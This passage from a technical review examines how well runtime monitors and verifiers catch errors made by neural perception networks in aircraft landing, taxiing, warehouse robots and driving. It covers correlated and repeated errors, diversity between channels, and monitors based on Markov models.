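Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the safety gain from combining them is nearly the sum of their separate gains. All three together reject about half of the errors. They also say that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

The last two columns suggest that, on these images, neither monitor predicts the network's mistakes noticeably better than chance. The operational domain monitor rejects 23% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, a difference that chance alone could produce in a test with about 450 wrong answers. The same is true of the out-of-distribution monitor and of the two combined. Their gains add up because they reject different images, so together they reject more images, some of which the network misclassified.

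Together, the three monitors reject 41% of the images and lower the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105. Rejecting the same share at random would lower it to 0.120. The network is wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accept, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. An engineer who saw only that the residual hazard had nearly halved would badly overestimate how far to trust an accepted answer.

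Only the out-of-model-scope monitor clearly does better than chance, and it is the only one that uses the network's own output. Pairing it with the domain monitor gives the same residual hazard (0.127) as pairing the domain and distribution monitors, but reduces availability by 0.203 instead of 0.275.

The other two monitors serve a different purpose. An aircraft outside its planned approach should not rely on the network, even if the network happens to be right, because nobody has shown that it works there. The out-of-distribution monitor was also kept simple to illustrate the principle, and a more refined novelty detector might do better.

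Residual hazard counts missed runways and misplaced ones together, although a missed runway leaves the aircraft without a position and a misplaced one could give it a false position. It also leaves out failures of the fallback, which the hazard equation includes. The printed figures also disagree slightly. Each image contains one runway and the network finds 78.1% of them, so it should be wrong on at least 21.9% of the images, but the paper gives an error rate of 20.2%. The two figures may come from different confidence thresholds. The difference is too small to change the comparison between monitors.

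### What image corruption does to the monitors

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the same test images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. They left out the domain monitor because the aircraft's position data stayed the same, so it could not detect the corruptions. The table gives five of the fifteen cases, with percentages calculated from the paper's figures.

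| Corruption | Network wrong | Out-of-distribution: wrong / right answers rejected | Out-of-model-scope: wrong / right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Defocus blur, severe | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Noise, severe | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

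The out-of-distribution monitor scores very well here on the paper's own measures, with a residual hazard of zero in several cases, because it rejects every image or nearly every one. In severe noise, where the network is wrong on four images out of five, that is the right decision. In medium fog, the network is still right on 74% of the images, about the same share as for slightly brightened images, and the monitor rejects most of those correct answers. Dario and colleagues defend this as a precaution, arguing that such conditions are rare enough for a high rejection rate to be acceptable, which may be true for an airport with little fog.

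The out-of-model-scope monitor, the best of the three on clean images, becomes misleading in severe noise. It rejects 46% of the right answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so the network is wrong on 89% of the accepted images and 36% of the rejected ones. A likely reason is that the monitor checks the logits of detected runways. If noise prevents the network from detecting any runway, the monitor has no logits to check and accepts the answer. The paper does not confirm this, but a monitor designed this way would not catch missed runways, which noise should make more common.

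A monitor of a network's internal values can also learn from mistakes instead of correct answers, as Păsăreanu and colleagues' taxiway verifier does. The verifier more than halved the share of right headings that the network classified as left, an error that can lead directly to a forbidden steering command, but it made almost no difference for left headings. Acceptance can therefore substantially reduce a dangerous error, but an engineer has to check its effect on each error separately.

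### Checkers trained on a different question

A second network is useful as a check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), tried to achieve this for traffic signs by training the checking networks on different images and giving them easier tasks. One network identifies the sign's shape and another its colours. If both results fit the main network's answer, a specialist network for that type of sign, such as danger signs, then checks it too. If any check fails, the system gives no decision.

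On 10,000 test images, the main network alone was wrong on 3.88%. With the checkers, the system left 5.61% of the images undecided and was wrong on 0.69% of the rest. The checkers therefore rejected 83% of the wrong answers and only about 2.5% of the right ones, a far better ratio than any of the landing monitors achieved. However, the tasks differ, and traffic signs suit this method because they come in five standard shapes and their colours follow fixed rules, unlike runways or pedestrians.

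Agarwal and colleagues also broke the result down by kind of error, which is rare in this literature. They measured how similar each pair of the 43 classes was by comparing the distributions of the main network's logits. They ranked the network's vulnerability to confusing each pair as low (the least similar quarter of pairs), moderate (the middle half) or high (the most similar quarter). The table shows how many errors of each kind the main network made and how many the checkers caught.

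| Vulnerability | Errors, original images | Caught | Errors, random noise added | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 100% | 27 | 100% |
| Moderate | 103 | 94% | 197 | 88% |
| High | 284 | 79% | 564 | 69% |

The system's design makes the checkers weakest where the main network makes most of its mistakes. A stop sign differs from a yield sign in both shape and colour, so three networks would have to be wrong before the system accepted that confusion. Two speed limit signs share the same shape and colours, so only the specialist network guards against confusing them. How serious this weakness is depends on the hazard. Confusing similar signs is not always dangerous, but mistaking a low speed limit for a high one is.

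Li and colleagues had already considered the danger of errors when designing a checker a year earlier, in DeepDyve. Because every disagreement triggers a rerun of the large network, they trained the small checker network to imitate it, including its wrong labels. Agreement between the two is therefore good evidence against a hardware fault but poor evidence that the answer is right, so this checker cannot do what Agarwal and colleagues' checkers do.

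Their way of choosing a checker is still useful for ordinary mistakes. It starts from a risk impact matrix, in which the entry I[i, j] states how bad it is to mistake class i for class j. They then score a checker by its weighted coverage:

weighted coverage = Σ (detected errors from i to j) × I[i, j] / Σ (all errors from i to j) × I[i, j]

When the robot's ordinary mistakes are weighted equally, the confidence check has a coverage of 86%, since it rejects 8,800 of the 10,246 wrong answers. If a missed collision course is counted as fifty times as bad as a false alarm, coverage falls to 72%. The lower figure describes the check more accurately, but it should still be reported alongside the loss of availability, because rejecting every input gives a coverage of 100% under any weights.

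Li and colleagues also used the weights to simplify the checker's task. If confusing two classes, such as cats and dogs, does little harm, the checker can treat them as one class and will disagree with the large network less often. Their algorithm merges pairs of classes in order of increasing risk, and the designer picks the best stopping point. On CIFAR-10 this cut the extra computation from 9.2% to 6.9%, while weighted coverage fell by less than one percentage point. With equal weights the reduction was negligible, so nearly all of the benefit came from weighting some mistakes more heavily than others.

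In that experiment, though, Li and colleagues based the impact weights on the large network's precision for each class, not on a hazard analysis. They gave an impact of 1 to the quarter of classes on which the network was least precise and 100 to the others, reasoning that nobody should trust a network's answers on classes it handles badly. In a further test with 100 classes, they gave the 75 least precise an impact of zero. This is close to backwards for a safety case, because a network that often gets pedestrians wrong most needs a check on pedestrians. Li and colleagues do say that system designers should set the real values, and the method works with any weights.

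### Whether a weak verifier can do harm

Calinescu and colleagues can reply that their method never assumes an accepted answer is right. The search uses the rates measured under each verdict to choose a controller, so the controller can ignore a useless verifier. They prove that adding a weak verifier does no harm as long as the rates are exact.

The reply also shows that the robot's confidence check is more useful than its effect on the miss rate suggests. Rejecting a correct warning causes no extra delay if the robot waits after every warning anyway. Rejecting a correct "clear" does delay the robot, but the check rejects only 25% of those, compared with 66% of the wrong ones. If the robot instead ignored a random 25% of its "clear" answers, it would drive into 7.1% of collision courses at the first look, compared with 3.2% with the check. A controller can make good use of the check's verdict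 because, when a quarter of encounters are collision courses, an accepted "clear" is wrong 1.8% of the time and a rejected one 9.6%, compared with 3.9% for a "clear" without any verdict.

This defence works only while the measured error rates hold, and the landing study shows that they can change with image noise. On clean images, the network is wrong on 18% of the answers that the out-of-model-scope monitor accepts and 38% of those it rejects, so a controller designed on clean images would rely more on accepted answers. In severe noise, the network is wrong more often on accepted answers than on rejected ones. The controller would then rely more on the less reliable answers, and it would be safer without the monitor.

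Separate tables for clean and noisy images would solve the problem if the system could identify which table applies. A novelty check is better suited to that task than to predicting individual mistakes, which supports Dario and colleagues' decision to run the out-of-distribution monitor first. In severe noise their monitor rejected every image, so the misleading verdicts never reached the controller. In medium frosted blur, however, the network's error rate nearly doubled, to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as on clean ones.

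## Do errors repeat from one input to the next?

The taxiing aircraft and the warehouse robot both respond to a rejected answer by taking another image. This helps only if the second result can differ from the first. If fog or a dirty lens caused the first mistake, it will probably still be there a moment later.

System models usually don't account for repeated errors and draw every answer and every verdict independently. The 2025 model by Peper and colleagues draws a new random environment at each time step. Watson and colleagues keep the light constant within a scenario but still treat two dark images from the same spot as independent.

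### Rejected readings in a row

The taxiway verifier rejects 17.9% of images. In the model by Păsăreanu and colleagues, each new reading fails the check with this probability, whatever happened before. The probability of three failures in a row is then 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The system aborts after ten failures in a row, which have a probability of about 3 in 100 million. Over 30 steering decisions, this adds up to about one in a million. Păsăreanu and colleagues report abort probabilities of that order and take them as a sign that the fail-safe works well.

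Suppose instead that a rejected reading leads to another rejection with probability r. The chance of n rejections in a row is then

0.179 × rⁿ⁻¹

| Chance that a rejection repeats (r) | Three in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 17.9% (independent readings) | 0.6% | 0.000003% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 17.9% | 17.9% |

In the last row, the verdict depends entirely on the scene, so more readings don't help and the pilot has to take over on more than one in six decisions.

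Rejection depends on the situation. In the published counts, the verifier rejects 5% of images with a left heading, 19% with a right heading and 21% with a straight one. The model uses the average for all three, though Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. Using separate rates for heading alone raises the chance of three rejections only from 0.57% to 0.74%. Light could matter more, but the counts don't record light or which images came from the same place, so nobody can calculate r from them.

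Repeated rejections reduce the system's availability, and repeated mistakes reduce its safety. If errors are independent, the aircraft's risk of leaving the taxiway within three decisions is 0.9% without the verifier and 0.4% with it. The aircraft leaves the taxiway after failing twice to steer back to the centre line. If the second failure always follows the first, because the camera image has barely changed, the same model gives a risk of 5.6% without the verifier and 3.7% with it. The verifier then removes only a third of the risk instead of more than half.

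### The robot that waits

When the warehouse robot waits, its model redraws whether another machine is nearby, whether it is on a collision course, and what the network outputs. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) uses the same wait-and-recheck loop. Redrawing all three is reasonable if the other machine has driven off after five seconds, but not if it has stopped in the aisle.

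The next table applies the earlier joint rates to a robot that drives only when a "clear" output is accepted or no other machine is present.

| What changes between looks | Collision | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| New scene and new answer, until the robot drives | 1.2% | 0% |
| Same scene, new answer, up to 3 looks | 1.9% | 23% |
| Same scene, new answer, up to 10 looks | 5.6% | 14% |
| Same scene and same answer | 0.6% | 45% |

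The robot is safest when its errors repeat. If the scene stays the same but the answers vary, the network may mistakenly produce an accepted "clear" on any new look, and one is enough to send the robot forward. In the 20% of cases where a machine stays in its way, the robot would eventually hit it if the number of looks were unlimited. If the answers repeat, the robot gets stuck instead.

A rule that requires several matching answers has the opposite weakness. On the same collision course, the probability of three accepted "clear" answers in a row is 0.003% if the errors are independent and 3.2% if they always repeat. An engineer therefore can't make a model cautious just by assuming more repetition. It is safer to calculate both extremes and see which is worse for the rule.

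### Misses that last

Object detectors on real vehicles do miss the same object several times in a row. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe a car in the KITTI driving data that a laser-based detector followed for some time, lost for three time steps and then found again. They attribute the failure to the car's distance and to black surfaces, which absorb laser light.

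Suppose a tracker assigns a probability of 0.999 that a car is present, and the detector then misses three times in a row. The detector misses 5% of objects overall. If misses are independent, three in a row are so unlikely for a real car that the probability drops to 0.11. Motro and Ghosh add a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist from one time step to the next. With the same long-run miss rate and a half-life of one time step, the probability drops only to 0.875. In this example, three misses straight after a detection are about 55 times as likely as they would be if misses were independent.

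Motro and Ghosh chose these rates for illustration. Their tests on KITTI provide better evidence. In those tests, allowing for persistent failures notably improved tracking with all three detectors.

When errors tend to repeat, assuming they are independent underestimates the probability of a run of errors, and the underestimate gets worse as the run gets longer. In the hazard analysis from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, a crash requires 14 misses in a row. For a detector that misses 10% of frames, the probability of 14 straight misses is 1 in 100 trillion if misses are independent, but 2.5% if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

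*The missing link* (2021), which offers a template for safety cases about perception, makes one claim about errors in single frames and another about the dangerous sequence of errors, and uses a "linking expression" to bound the second using the first. The expression can differ between conditions. For example, rain or snow may cause a series of errors in an oncoming car's measured position, so that the system misjudges the car's speed and turns left in front of it. In dry weather, an engineer might be able to defend multiplying the single-frame error rates. In rain, the only bound that needs no further evidence is the single-frame rate itself, because a sequence of errors can't occur more often than the least frequent error in it.

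### How many tests a video contains

Repetition also weakens the test evidence. A car that films one pedestrian for a second at 30 frames per second has 30 images but has met only one pedestrian. Statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size. For n frames in clips of m frames each,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors on two frames of the same clip. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the network gets either every frame of a clip wrong or none. The table shows a test with 30,000 frames from 1,000 encounters and no misses, with approximate bounds from the rule of three.

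| Correlation within a clip | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 7,692 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 1,935 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a weak correlation reduces the effective sample size by three quarters. A test without any misses gives no information about ρ, so the cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count each encounter as one observation. Filming at a higher frame rate then adds no evidence, and the tester has to record encounters with more pedestrians.

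If a developer splits video frames at random into training and test data, nearly identical frames from the same clip end up in both sets, and the measured error rate is too low. The developer should assign whole clips to one set or the other.

### When the network and the verifier share a weakness

The same reasoning applies to a network and a verifier that look at the same input. Engineers of dependable systems have studied this for decades under the name "diversity", which means using two differently built "channels" in the hope that they won't fail together.

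If two diverse channels failed independently, they would need far less testing than a single channel. Each would need a failure rate of only 1 in 100 for both to fail together at most once in 10,000 inputs. About 300 tests of each channel could support that rate, whereas a single channel would need about 30,000 tests to support a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this saving is usually out of reach. The key idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* puts it, is that inputs vary in difficulty. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that channel A fails on an input of kind x, and θ_B(x) the same for channel B. Suppose the failures are independent for any given kind of input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is still

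P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for both channels, so the covariance in their model can't be negative. The more general formula above comes from Littlewood and Miller. Rushby warns in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that the covariance is hard to estimate, and adds that the same considerations apply to a system and its monitor.

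In this made-up example, a network looks for people in camera images, and a verifier with its own detector flags an error if the network has missed someone. A tenth of the people are in fog.

| | Share of people | Network misses | Verifier fails to object | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Fog | 10% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 4.9% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

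Multiplying the two averages gives 0.33%, a sixth of the true figure. The other 1.7 percentage points are the covariance, nearly all of which comes from the fog.

Suppose instead that the verifier used radar and failed on 7.5% of people in clear view but only 0.5% in fog. Its average failure rate would still be 6.8%, but both channels would fail together on just 0.09% of people. That is lower than independence would predict, because the covariance is now negative. The two verifiers have the same average failure rate, so an engineer could not use it to choose between them.

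Experiments mostly find that separately developed channels fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a robust result, replicated in studies sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes because parts of the problem are inherently difficult. Even when two networks fail on the same input, comparing their outputs exposes the error if their wrong answers differ.

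Neural networks show the same pattern. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found correlated errors between networks that do the same vision task. They then simulated different sensors by giving the networks up to five flat projections of three-dimensional handwritten digits. The errors became less correlated, but not enough to reduce test data as much as independence would allow. Results on digits may not carry over to traffic, where fog can affect a camera and a laser scanner at once. But a verifier that uses the network's own confidence has no separate view of the scene, so there is even less reason to expect its errors to be independent of the network's.

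### A verifier that might be perfect

There is one case in which multiplying is safe. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex channel A with a known failure rate and a channel B so simple, and so thoroughly analysed, that it may have no faults at all. If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

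If B is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, the bound uses the worst case, in which B fails every time A does. The bound doesn't need the covariance because whether B has a fault is fixed before the system receives any input.

Suppose a network misses 1 in 100 people and engineers are 95% confident that a laser-based braking check is perfect. The chance that both fail is then at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000.

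This argument helps little with most verifiers of neural networks. The robot's confidence check accepted 180 missed collision courses in testing, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound equals the network's own miss rate. The argument also helps little with a robustness check, which can accept wrong answers even if its software is flawless.

Some dependence also remains between an assessor's beliefs about A and B. An assessor who learns that A is worse than expected, perhaps because the engineers misunderstood the hazard, has reason to doubt B as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

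### What joint counts settle

Counting joint errors directly avoids this problem for single inputs. The robot's joint rate of 3.2% already includes the covariance, which is the one-percentage-point difference between that rate and the 4.2% that random acceptance would give, so nobody has to assume anything about it. People are tempted to multiply separate rates mainly when two suppliers have tested the network and the verifier separately. Running both on the same labelled inputs solves this.

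A joint count includes each encounter only once, so it cannot show whether an error repeats at the next look. With a simulator, the engineers could easily check this by letting each of the 180 accepted misses run on for a moment and classifying it again. If errors were independent from one look to the next, about 6 of the encounters still on a collision course would be accepted misses a second time. If 60 were, the robot's model would need a state for "missed last time", with its own error rates.

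### Monitoring over a window

A system can also track its own errors. Fan and Lin extended DeepDECS, the method behind the warehouse robot, with a monitor that checks the network's accuracy over a sliding window of 1,000 labelled inputs. If accuracy falls below 90%, or the robot breaks its safety or time requirement, the system retrains the network, measures a new confusion matrix and uses PRISM to select a new controller. A duplicate component does this while the original keeps the robot running.

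Tests of the method covered about 150,000 simulated steps. The initial training data came from one tiny part of the input space, so the network was bound to perform poorly elsewhere. The robot had to have at least a 90% probability of avoiding collisions.

| | Accuracy | Steps without collision |
|---|---|---|
| With repair | 85.9% | 90.5% |
| Without repair | 68.6% | 78.6% |
| Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% |

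These results are for inputs from the whole input space. When the inputs drifted gradually, safety was 91.3% with repair and 82.5% without. In both experiments, the unrepaired network did worse than random guessing. In the first, it also did slightly worse than a robot that always drives, whose safety is 80% under the model.

The repaired network's average accuracy stayed below 90%, the threshold for triggering a repair, so the system was probably retraining much of the time. The monitor also needs true labels, which a simulator provides automatically. Accuracy measured over 1,000 inputs can show that a network has become unreliable, but not that three looks at the same stopped machine will all fail. Fan and Lin's model still samples the result of each look independently.

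### Models that remember

A hidden Markov model can represent errors that persist. In this model, conditions change between states that nobody observes directly, such as clear air and fog, and each state makes certain readings more or less likely. Suppose fog is present 10% of the time, and a verifier rejects 10% of images in clear air and 60% in fog. After one rejection the probability of fog is 40%, and after three in a row it is 96% if the weather hasn't changed. A fourth rejection then has a probability of 58%, compared with 15% in a model that treats rejections as independent. Repeated rejections are therefore a good reason for the system to stop retrying and call for help.

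In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), Skurka, Junges and colleagues learn such models from simulated runs. They give each transition a range of probabilities, which starts almost as wide as 0 to 1 and narrows as data arrive. During operation, the monitor uses the readings so far to calculate the risk of a violation within a set number of steps, taking the highest value that any model in those ranges allows. If the true model lies within the ranges, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor would from the same readings. The learning procedure also looks for sequences where the risk is still uncertain and collects more data on them.

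Their benchmarks include an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, and one robot keeping clear of another. In a typical case, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability understated the risk for almost half of the sequences, while a monitor that used ranges almost never did. Most of the understatements were small, but in a benchmark they built around rarely visited states, the single estimates made some high-risk sequences look low-risk. In one of the robot benchmarks, using ranges increased the computing time from 1.8 to 20 milliseconds per estimate, which would still be fast enough for many systems.

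The method depends on the engineer choosing the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables from the learner in a toy benchmark based on snakes and ladders, the monitor with ranges also understated the risk. A model without a state for fog is likewise missing a variable, and its ranges, however wide, describe errors that are independent from one image to the next. Model size also limits the method. The largest benchmark, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours, and the results for the next largest were far from the ideal monitor's.

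### Failure rates that depend on the hazard

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) build persistence into a model of a self-driving car. The model has eight states, based on whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is moving fast or slowly, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They use recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states.

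In the model, the perception system may overlook a hazard when it appears, and the hazard then stays overlooked for a random time, which averages 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections and 2.9 seconds in slow driving at an intersection. A miss therefore persists across frames instead of being sampled again for each one. The driving software, including any safety monitor, has one failure rate after a timely detection and another after a late one, so the model can also represent a car whose driving software fails more often after its perception has failed.

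In one set of calculations, perception overlooks 1 in 1,000 hazards and the driving software fails only after late detections. The chance of a serious accident within 9,100 hours is then about 1 in 1,000. The same failure probability is most harmful between intersections when the vehicle is moving fast, and at intersections when it is moving slowly.

Popov and colleagues then assumed that the driving software was up to 1,000 times as likely to fail after a late detection as after a timely one. This hardly changed the result, because both failures had to occur on the same hazard and they had set the chance of overlooking a hazard at 1 in 10,000 or less. They call such values very optimistic for perception alone, and they assumed many of the accident rates instead of measuring them. If a perception system overlooks 1 hazard in 100, this dependence could change the result substantially.

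In this model, errors also persist only until the hazard ends. The model treats errors on the next hazard as independent, even if the same dirty lens is still on the camera. Covering that case would require adding a state for the lens and measuring how often it gets dirty and how long it stays dirty.
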